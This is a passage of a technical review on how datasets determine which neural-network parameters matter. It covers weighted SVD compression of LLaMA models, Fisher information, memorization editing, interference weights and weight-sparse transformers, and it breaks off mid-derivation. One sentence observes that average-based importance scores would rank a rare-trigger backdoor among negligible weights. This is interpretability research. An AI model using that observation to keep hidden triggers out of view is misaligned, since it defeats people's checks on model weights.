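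The paper applied this to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The bound was informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, and the researchers reduced this part by penalizing it when they trained the crosscoder. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% without it. The method also depends on data, because the crosscoder learns its features from activations and the proof concerns the model's loss on a dataset.

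### Stating the property

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise statement to prove. Such a statement is easy to write for Max-of-K, where the right answer is the largest number. It is also easy to write when the property doesn't depend on the task, as when a tensor similarity of 1 certifies that two bilinear networks compute proportional functions. But people often train a network because they can't write down the rule they want it to follow, such as a rule for telling from the pixels whether an image shows a frog.

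Verifiers of image classifiers therefore prove something narrower, for example that every image very close to a particular test image gets the same label. Each proof covers a vast number of images, but the dataset determines which ones. A new photograph of a frog will almost certainly be too far from every test image for any of these proofs to cover it.

Some properties of language models are easy to state, such as that a certain token never gets a probability above one half, but it is hard to prove a bound tight enough to be useful. A bound of 1, for example, would hold for every input but be useless, because no probability can exceed 1.

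Other properties of language are hard to state at all. One benchmark in the 2025 competition uses a classifier meant to recognize when someone is asking a chatbot if it is a robot. The benchmark's designers generated many rewordings of each question and used a separate language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all versions of each question, and the verifiers had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The box includes points that may not correspond to any sentence, and rewordings that nobody generated could fall outside it.

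## How does data decide which parameters matter?

A proof about every input gives inputs that never occur the same weight as inputs that occur constantly. To find which parameters a network relies on, researchers usually weight inputs by how often they occur. They can calculate each parameter's importance this way exactly for a single linear layer and approximately for a whole network. In both cases, changing the dataset can reverse the parameters' ranking.

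### One linear layer

Suppose a layer computes Wx, and we change its weights from W to W + Δ. The output changes by Δx, and the average squared length of that change over the data is

trace(Δ S Δᵀ)

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. When every input has a mean of zero, S is the activation covariance. If there is only one weight and we delete it, the formula reduces to w² × E[x²].

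For example, take the matrix W = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with zero means and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. W has singular values of 10 and 1, so SVD ranks the first direction higher. But deleting the first direction changes the output by only 10² × 0.01² = 0.01 in mean square, while deleting the second changes it by 1² × 1² = 1.

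To rank the directions by their effect on this data, we can multiply W by the square root of S before taking the SVD:

W S^(1/2) = diag(10 × 0.01, 1 × 1) = diag(0.1, 1)

The first direction now ranks last, and the squares of the singular values, 0.01 and 1, are exactly the effects of deleting each direction.

*Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any weight matrix. If we keep the k largest pieces of the weighted matrix and then undo the weighting, the squared error on the data is the sum of the squares of the singular values we dropped, and no other matrix with k pieces has a smaller error. We can't undo the weighting if some direction never occurs in the data, because S^(1/2) then has no inverse. The paper therefore adds a small constant to the diagonal of S, which amounts to assuming that every direction varies at least a little.

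### Testing the weighting on language models

Engineers often compress a language model by keeping only the top few pieces of each weight matrix, so they have measured how much the weighting helps. They report perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. A model that gives n tokens equal probability has a perplexity of n.

In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Plain SVD raised the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.68 to 20,061, while SVD weighted using 256 samples of text raised it only to 7.94. For an n × n matrix, removing 20% of the parameters means discarding 60% of the pieces, because storing k pieces takes 2kn numbers and the budget is 0.8n².

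Plain SVD did much less damage to larger models. The same cut gave a perplexity of 946 at 13 billion parameters, 54 at 30 billion and 11.27 at 65 billion. The strongest directions in larger models may match their inputs better, or larger models may have more spare capacity.

Even the weighted SVD measures only how much one layer's output changes. Activations differ in scale between layers, and later layers amplify some changes and are barely affected by others, so the same error can be harmless in one layer and very damaging in another. Abbasi and colleagues pooled the weighted singular values from all of LLaMA-7B's matrices and dropped the smallest ones until 40% of the parameters were gone. This gave a perplexity of 32,750, compared with 13.11 when the same share was removed from every matrix.

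### Fisher information

Fisher information measures the effect of a parameter change on the network's final output. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to output y on input x, and let g be the gradient of log p(y|x), which lists how quickly that log-probability changes with each parameter. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[g gᵀ]

averaged over inputs x from the data and outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions. No one has to label the data.

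We can use F to estimate how far a small parameter change d moves the predictions. The standard measure of distance here is the KL divergence, which is the average drop in log p(y|x) when y comes from the original predictions. To second order, the log-probability changes by

g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p. The first term averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their changes sum to 0. H equals (∇²p)/p − g gᵀ, and its first part averages to zero for the same reason, so the average of H is −F. That leaves

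KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

A model with one weight shows what goes into F. Suppose there are two possible outputs, and the model gives the first one the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The gradient is (1 − p)x for the first output and −px for the second. Squaring these and averaging gives

F = E[x² p(1 − p)]

The factor x² measures the size of the input, and p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the prediction is. The second factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A small change to the weight therefore has about 250 times less effect on a nearly certain prediction than on an evenly split one.

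For a large network, F is far too big to write out. A single 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 17 million weights, so its part of F has about 280 trillion entries. In 2015 James Martens and Roger Grosse proposed an approximation, K-FAC, that splits each layer's part into two much smaller matrices. Let h be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then h xᵀ, and a weight change Δ alters the log-probability by hᵀΔx. If x and h are independent, the average of their product splits, and

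KL ≈ ½ trace(G Δ S Δᵀ), with G = E[h hᵀ]

In matrix notation this is F ≈ G ⊗ S, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of G by the whole of S. G and S have about 17 million entries each. S records which directions the inputs use, and G records which directions of the layer's output affect the predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also uses a Fisher estimate to score virtual weights.

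The independence assumption can fail, although *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) describes it as accurate in practice. In the one-weight model, the assumption means approximating E[x² p(1 − p)] by E[x²] × E[p(1 − p)]. Suppose w is 3, and x is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. The true value is about 0.023, but the approximation gives 0.074, because p(1 − p) is largest when x is 0 and the weight has no effect.

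Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately in *Complete-SVD* by compressing Llama 2-7B. Their gradient matrix differs slightly from G because it counts changes to every token's score equally, however likely the token is. The statistics came from WikiText-2, on which the original model had a perplexity of 5.47.

| Weighting used in the SVD | 20% of parameters removed | 40% removed |
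|---|---|---|
| None | 19,438 | 44,495 |
| Gradients only | 21.8 | 290 |
| Inputs only | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Both | 7.5 | 13.3 |

Removing 40% of the parameters without any weighting made the model do worse than if it had given all of its roughly 32,000 tokens equal probability. Either kind of weighting prevented most of the damage, but the input weighting helped more.

Kalle and colleagues also tried the true Fisher weighting, this time removing 10% of the parameters of Llama 3-8B. It gave a slightly better perplexity than counting all tokens equally on WikiText-2 (8.3 against 8.7), but a worse one on another collection of text, the Penn Treebank (27.1 against 23.0). A likely reason for the worse result is that Fisher information gives little weight to changes to tokens that the model assigns low probability on the WikiText-2 sample, though some of those tokens are probable in other text.

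### Flat directions

A flat direction is a way of changing the parameters that leaves the outputs on the data unchanged, or nearly so. If a direction d is exactly flat, dᵀFd is zero. In a steep direction, meaning one with high curvature, even a small change alters the outputs.

Some directions are flat for every possible input. If we double all the weights into a ReLU, including its bias, and halve the weights out of it, the network's output doesn't change. Likewise, an attention head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product, so many pairs of matrices are equivalent. We can find these directions from the network's architecture without any data.

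Other directions are flat only on a particular dataset. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of this flatness. The activations in a layer may be linearly dependent, as when x₁ always equals x₂, and each dependence gives one flat direction for every neuron in the next layer. The gradients passed back to a layer may also be linearly dependent. Two ReLUs may be active on exactly the same examples, so that we can mix their weights and undo the mixing in the next layer.

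The weights along these directions may still affect outputs on new data. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights, reduces the problem. For example, 5x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ + 3x₂ give the same output whenever x₁ = x₂, but the squared weights sum to 26 in the first and 18 in the second. Weight decay therefore favours the second, whose output stays the same if x₁ and x₂ differ in new data but their sum is unchanged. This argument is reasonable if training has run long enough to remove the unneeded weights, but it may not have.

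For the diag(10, 1) matrix, if a new dataset raises the standard deviation of the first input from 0.01 to 1, the effect of deleting the first direction rises from 0.01 to 100. Language models show a similar but less extreme effect. *FLRC* (2025) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B after the method from *SVD-LLM* removed 10% of its parameters, using statistics from either WikiText-2 or C4, a large collection of web pages.

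| Source of the statistics | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.81 | 11.33 |
| WikiText-2 | 14.72 | 48.03 |
| C4 | 38.01 | 29.63 |

The version compressed with WikiText-2 lost directions that mattered on C4, and the version compressed with C4 lost directions that mattered on WikiText-2. In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked pieces of one matrix in LLaMA-7B were important for both WikiText-2 and MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. The importance of the lower-ranked pieces depended heavily on the dataset, and the ones that mattered for MathQA were more scattered.

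Flat directions can also measure how much of a network is used to process its data. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues project each layer's weights onto the directions that its inputs and outputs occupy, then count the directions that remain. Based on the weights alone, the layers of the image classifier ViT-B/16 use 94% of the available directions on average. This falls to 35% on ImageNet, the photographs the network was trained on. For the larger ViT-L/16, it falls from 81% to 20%. Some later layers of the older network VGG11 use 23 of 512 directions on CIFAR-10. Networks use 10–20% more of their layers on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten.

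These percentages depend on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Garg and colleagues chose the number of directions by allowing a loss of 0.1% at each projection, then recovered most of the lost accuracy with further training. The 0.1% limit left ViT-B/16 with 48% of its parameters, while a limit of 0.01% left it with 76%.

### Separating memorized text from general skills

If parts of a network serve different kinds of input, curvature might help to separate them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with passages that the language model OLMo-2 7B had memorized word for word.

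They estimated G and S from about 20 million tokens of text and rewrote the weight matrices in terms of the eigenvectors of G and S. Each piece of a weight matrix then pairs one eigenvector of G with one of S, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. In three of the model's 32 MLP layers, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. This removes the directions that the data barely uses, regardless of how large the network's weights are along them.

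Given the first 64 tokens of each test passage, the model could recite 99.9% of the passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% afterwards. For a separate set of famous quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84.

The edit affected different skills very differently:

| Type of task | Performance kept after the edit |
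|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It still recalled most common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic suffered because the model had memorized the answers or because exact calculation uses specialized directions.

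Plain SVD suppressed recitation nearly as well as the curvature method. After SVD, the model still recited 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, and its perplexity was 22.49. The researchers suggest that the matrix's strongest directions may line up with the main directions of its inputs, though they did not test this directly. The curvature method did better on a smaller version of the model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after SVD. It also did better on an image classifier that had memorized random labels for a tenth of its training images. After either edit, the classifier gave the random label for only 3.5% of those images, but it gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the curvature edit and 58.9% after SVD.

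This is decent evidence that one can find much of the relevant structure in the weights alone. But both edits relied on data, because the researchers used examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit. They also don't claim to have erased the memories, which might return with further training.

### When the quadratic estimate fails

The formula ½ dᵀFd estimates the KL divergence for small changes, but deleting part of a network can be a large change. In the one-weight model, suppose w is 10 and x is always 1. The model gives the first output a probability of almost 1, so F is only about 0.000045. For deleting the weight, the formula gives a KL divergence of ½ × 10² × 0.000045, or about 0.002. But without the weight, the model gives each output a probability of one half, and the actual divergence is 0.69, about 300 times as large.

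Moving the weights in a direction that looks perfectly flat can still change the network's output. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x, and both weights are zero. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so every gradient is zero, and so is any measure built from these gradients. If we change both weights to t, the output becomes t²x. The mean squared change is t⁴ × E[x²], which a formula with only second powers of t can't capture.

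Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures how many parameters matter using the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. If this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, λ is called the local learning coefficient. A direction in which the loss grows with the square of the distance moved contributes ½ to λ, a direction in which it grows with the fourth power contributes ¼, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. Twice λ therefore acts as a count of the parameters that matter.

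This count can depend on how small a change in the loss we care about. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. At losses well above c⁴, the w⁴ term dominates and w counts as half a parameter. Well below c⁴, the c²w² term dominates and w counts as a whole parameter. They suggest choosing a cutoff to suit the question, and say it is still an open problem how to choose it.

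Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated this quantity for individual attention heads in a two-layer transformer. They randomly shifted a head's weights near their trained values and measured how much the loss rose. Two heads that help continue repeated sequences such as "ABABA" had nearly identical scores on the full training distribution, but one scored much higher on computer code. When the researchers disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which fits a role in code.

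There is no known correct value to check these estimates against in a transformer, and the researchers trust the order of the scores more than their values. The method also assumes the loss is at a local minimum, which is often untrue during training. It handles degenerate directions better than F does, but still needs a dataset.

### What averages hide

All of these measures average over data, so a rare input can have a large effect and still contribute little to the score. Suppose a weight of 100 multiplies an input that is 1 in one example out of a million and 0 in all the others. Its score is

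w² × E[x²] = 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

A weight of 0.1 on an input that is always 1 has the same score as a large weight that is used on only one example in a million. Deleting the small weight never changes the output by more than 0.1, but deleting the large one changes it by 100 on the example that uses it. In general, a direction used once in a million inputs needs a thousand times the effect of a constantly used one to get the same score. If we estimate the score from a random sample of a million inputs, there is also a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the rare example and the estimate is zero.

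Merullo and colleagues rely on this effect. Earlier research had found that memorized examples are associated with unusually high curvature, which seems to contradict their method of deleting low-curvature directions. They explain that each memorized passage has high curvature in its own directions. Those directions look almost flat when averaged over the whole dataset, while the directions that many inputs share still have fairly high curvature.

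The method could therefore delete memorized passages without anyone specifying which ones. But the same ranking would also put a backdoor with a rare trigger near the bottom, along with weights that do nothing, because the average score doesn't distinguish between them.

Averages can also hide the inputs on which compression does the most damage. Zhu and colleagues split WikiText-2 into stretches of 2,048 tokens and measured the perplexity of a compressed LLaMA-7B on each one. Compression raised perplexity by a similar amount on most stretches but sharply on a few, even though the original model had no trouble with those. So they trained a small selector to choose which pieces of each matrix to use for a given prompt. Prompts with similar meanings tended to need similar pieces, and the selector improved average accuracy on a set of tasks by up to 10% when the model kept 60% of its parameters.

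Parameter decomposition also doesn't rely on a single average, and Braun and colleagues don't have to specify in advance which inputs each direction is flat on. Other methods decompose the gradients of individual examples.

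## Why can large weights be irrelevant or harmful?

Many of the large virtual weights in a transformer don't help on any input in its data, and some make its predictions worse. They arise when the network carries more features in its residual stream than the stream has dimensions. Other weights may be used on only one input in a million but still be essential for that input.

### How superposition creates unwanted connections

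Suppose a network stores three features in a stream with two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart, and then reads them out again. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of the direction that writes one and the direction that reads the other. For all three features, the virtual weights are

[[1, −½, −½], [−½, 1, −½], [−½, −½, 1]]

The 1s copy each feature to its own output. The −½s connect unrelated features and exist only because the directions overlap. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the outputs are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU on each output corrects them to 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both 1, the ReLUs give ½, ½ and 0, so both features lose half their strength. This error is rare when features rarely occur together, and tolerating it lets the network store a third feature.

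Training can't set these connections independently, because they all depend on a smaller set of numbers. In Turner, Wu and Batson's tiny language model, two matrices with about 2.1 million numbers between them determine 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly call this effect weight superposition. They studied it in a small network that copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights, which are side effects of sharing dimensions, were unrelated between the two. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of intended connections, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

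Larger language models show signs of the same problem. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked at a feature in an 18-layer model that makes the model name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. The researchers rescaled each virtual weight V between features i and j using their activations, a_i and a_j, on a dataset:

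V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

This score is zero for two features that are never active together, however large V is. Using it removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee. However, some connections with extremely small virtual weights also ranked highly, so the ranking depended heavily on the activation statistics. The score also misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so that important connection scores zero.

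### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson instead measured how each virtual weight affects the model's predictions. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads and no normalization, so its matrices can be multiplied exactly. To get units easier to interpret than neurons, they trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP layer using 4,096 features, few of which are active at once. Then they calculated every direct connection among the 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the 4,096 features and the 4,096 output tokens.

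| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| Input to output, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Input to feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 |
| Input to input, setting the attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 |
| **Total** | **331,350,016** |

The expanded version gives the same outputs as the original model if we add back the transcoder's small error in imitating the MLP layer. The features come from activations, so the analysis already depends on data, but the connections from input tokens to output tokens use only the model's own matrices.

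Their first score, effectiveness, estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Let a be the list of amounts that one weight contributes to the logits at some point in the text, and let p be the model's output probabilities there. The effectiveness of the weight is

½ E[Var_p(a)]

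where Var_p is the variance when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula is the Fisher estimate of the KL divergence, applied to a virtual weight.

For a weight w that connects directly to a single output token j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation at the weight's source. Suppose the source is a token that makes up one in every thousand tokens of text, so s is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. A weight of 10 towards an output with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.00000005. A weight of 1 towards an output with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.00008, which is 1,600 times as much.

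Effectiveness doesn't tell us whether the change makes predictions better or worse. For that, Turner, Wu and Batson used a second score, helpfulness, which is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that connects directly to output j, the loss at each point in the text rises by

log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × [1 if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0]

If output j is never correct when the source is active, the second term is always zero. A positive weight to j then makes the first term negative, so removing the weight always lowers the loss. A negative weight to j always counts as helpful, because it makes a wrong answer less likely.

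The researchers calculated effectiveness for all the virtual weights using about 537 million tokens of training text. Helpfulness takes much more computation to calculate for weights that don't connect directly to the output, and a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers therefore estimated helpfulness for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

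### Four examples

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, by the formula above this weight can only raise the loss there. It does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, the weight favouring "T" came first and the one favouring "E" second, and the other top weights also favoured plausible endings in capital letters.

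Large weights can be quite helpful. For example, the largest positive weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text favour the full stop used in East Asian writing and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as " European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes their order.

Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some of the most harmful weights are also highly effective, so they remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

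A large weight can also be misleading because another input cancels it. One feature responds to line breaks in repeated blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but it also receives information about position through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant amount. The large weights therefore wrongly suggest that the feature detects where a token is. Attention signals that the text is the right kind of code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from responding to them. These negative weights stand out in the effectiveness measure because the researchers calculated whether the feature would have switched on without each one.

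### How much can be removed?

If most of the 331 million weights are interference, removing them might leave a network small enough to read. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text from the same collection. The original model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

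| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

At every pruning level tested, removing the smallest virtual weights first did far more damage than removing the least effective ones first. But even sorting by effectiveness did not produce a small network, because the network performed much worse when only 1% of the weights were kept, roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

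The helpfulness scores suggest that a better ranking wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Counting only those whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero still leaves tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

That count probably overstates how many mechanisms there are to explain. A negative weight towards a token that never follows its source counts as helpful even if its sign is accidental, so about half of a random set of such weights would count as helpful. The benefit is concentrated in far fewer weights. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6%, or about 45 million, account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have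 a different effect.

They suspect that the remaining complexity comes from using individual tokens and features as the units. The model may instead group tokens into broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech. For example, one rule might be that a token ending a word is followed by a token beginning a new one. Writing this rule out token by token takes an enormous number of weights, but writing it in terms of categories could take very few. This is plausible, but no one has yet found units that make this model simple.

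### Training networks with few weights

One could instead prevent most connections from forming. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could connect to only a few parts of the residual stream, which made the network less likely to spread a feature across many of them.

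The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over the training data. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models.

One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without examples of the task.

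They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its main components have 283 connections, and other components that they left out of their description have 1,217 more. Still, they used their explanation to predict a failure outside the task's examples. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full network did often close long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

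Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

### Can a single weight be explained?

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does in text like the training data.

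The researchers removed one weight from an MLP layer, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and showed them to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify where the weight matters. For a function to pass, restoring the weight only in the places it selected had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight only in the other places could undo at most 25%. The function also couldn't select more than half of the text, which excluded descriptions such as "everywhere".

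For one weight, the function selected the words "import" and "from", and restoring the weight only at those words undid all the damage. A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

The researchers then tested the functions on text that the language model hadn't seen. A stricter test required the average score over ten more samples to be reliably high.

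| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on new text | Pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives only the results of the more generous test, which 17–35% of weights passed in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. The sparse models did much better on both tests, but most of their nonzero weights still failed. Some may have failed because a short Python function can't easily describe a property such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

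Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim show when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They also leave open whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of text.

### Small circuits can be wrong

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of the main results from Gao and colleagues, but found that their search can produce circuits the full model doesn't use. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit with about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". Choosing which parts of the network to delete had apparently created a new mechanism.

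Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second person, without using the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 runs that did well enough on these prompts. Many of the resulting circuits failed on prompts where both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun on 81% of those prompts, so it couldn't have been relying on the same shortcut.

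Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but not necessarily the idea of training sparse models. Drori also deleted components by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism applies less to the tests of single weights, which leave the rest of the network in place. To reveal a mechanism in sparse weights, a small, sensible-looking circuit also has to predict how the full network behaves on inputs that weren't used to find it.

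### Is interference a property of the weights?

We can tell from the matrices alone that the direct weight from "IN" to "utions" adds the same amount to the logit in any text. But to call it interference, Turner, Wu and Batson had to check what follows "IN" in the training data. If they had scored the same model on text where "utions" often followed "IN", the weight could have been helpful. By their definition, interference depends on both the weights and the dataset.

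Olah, Turner and Conerly also consider a definition that seems to depend less on data. It compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, the one it would have in an expanded network with room to set every connection separately. A single weight can then be partly intended and partly interference. But finding the ideal weights would require training the expanded network, which takes data and is impractical for large models.

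Overlap between features can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the networks reconstruct "Christmas". The benefit depends on the two words appearing together about as often as they did in training. In text that mentions December but not Christmas, the same overlap pushes the network towards wrongly reconstructing "Christmas".

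Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine the overlap between features with statistics on how the features are used. Their measure distinguishes helpful from harmful interference, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. Making these distinctions requires data, although the angles between feature directions come from the weights.

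### What happens on unusual inputs?

Interference between features that never occur together has little effect on the training loss, so training does little to limit it. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a toy network on two groups of 100 features, with only one group active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. These weights had no effect on the network's behavior on the training data, but they would affect how it processed an input that activated features from both groups.

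If a network reads a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction, the reading also includes a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps. Suppose 100 other features each have an overlap of 0.05. One of them adds only 0.05 to the reading when it is active with a value of 1, but all 100 together add 5. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so they rarely cause errors this large, but an attacker could look for inputs that do.

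In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks exploit interference between features. In small networks with known features, they used the weights to predict which change to the input would be most damaging. The attacks they then found by searching closely matched these predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

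Stevinson and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in image classifiers. An attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". The weights of the last layer predicted such side effects well when ten classes shared two dimensions, with an average correlation of 0.89, but the correlation was only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Before any attack, the two-dimensional network was 59% accurate, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that attacks can also succeed for other reasons.

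A weight that looks negligible on the training data can therefore matter a lot on other inputs. Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit. If the token's probability would otherwise be one in a million, the weight raises it to about seven in a million, which hardly affects the output. If an unusual context has already raised the probability to 5%, the same weight raises it to 28%. Someone using effectiveness scores measured on ordinary text would delete this weight, and the loss on that text would barely change. Turner, Wu and Batson tested their reduced models on the same kind of text that they had used for scoring, so the small rise of 0.01 nats doesn't measure how closely those models would match the original on unusual inputs.

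## What does training leave untouched in the weights?

Gradient descent changes a network's random starting weights only along directions that the training inputs use, so some structure in the trained weights is left over from the random start. This vestigial structure has little or no effect on the network's output for training data, but it can affect the output for unusual inputs.

### Why gradient descent moves weights only along its inputs

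Take a layer that computes z = Wx, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The gradient for the weights is then δxᵀ, so a step with learning rate η adds −ηδxᵀ to W. This moves each row of W by some multiple of x. After T steps on the inputs x(1) to x(T), the weights are

W_T = W_0 − η(δ(1)x(1)ᵀ + … + δ(T)x(T)ᵀ)

Now let v be a direction orthogonal to every one of these inputs. Each x(t)ᵀv is zero, so the whole sum disappears when we multiply by v:

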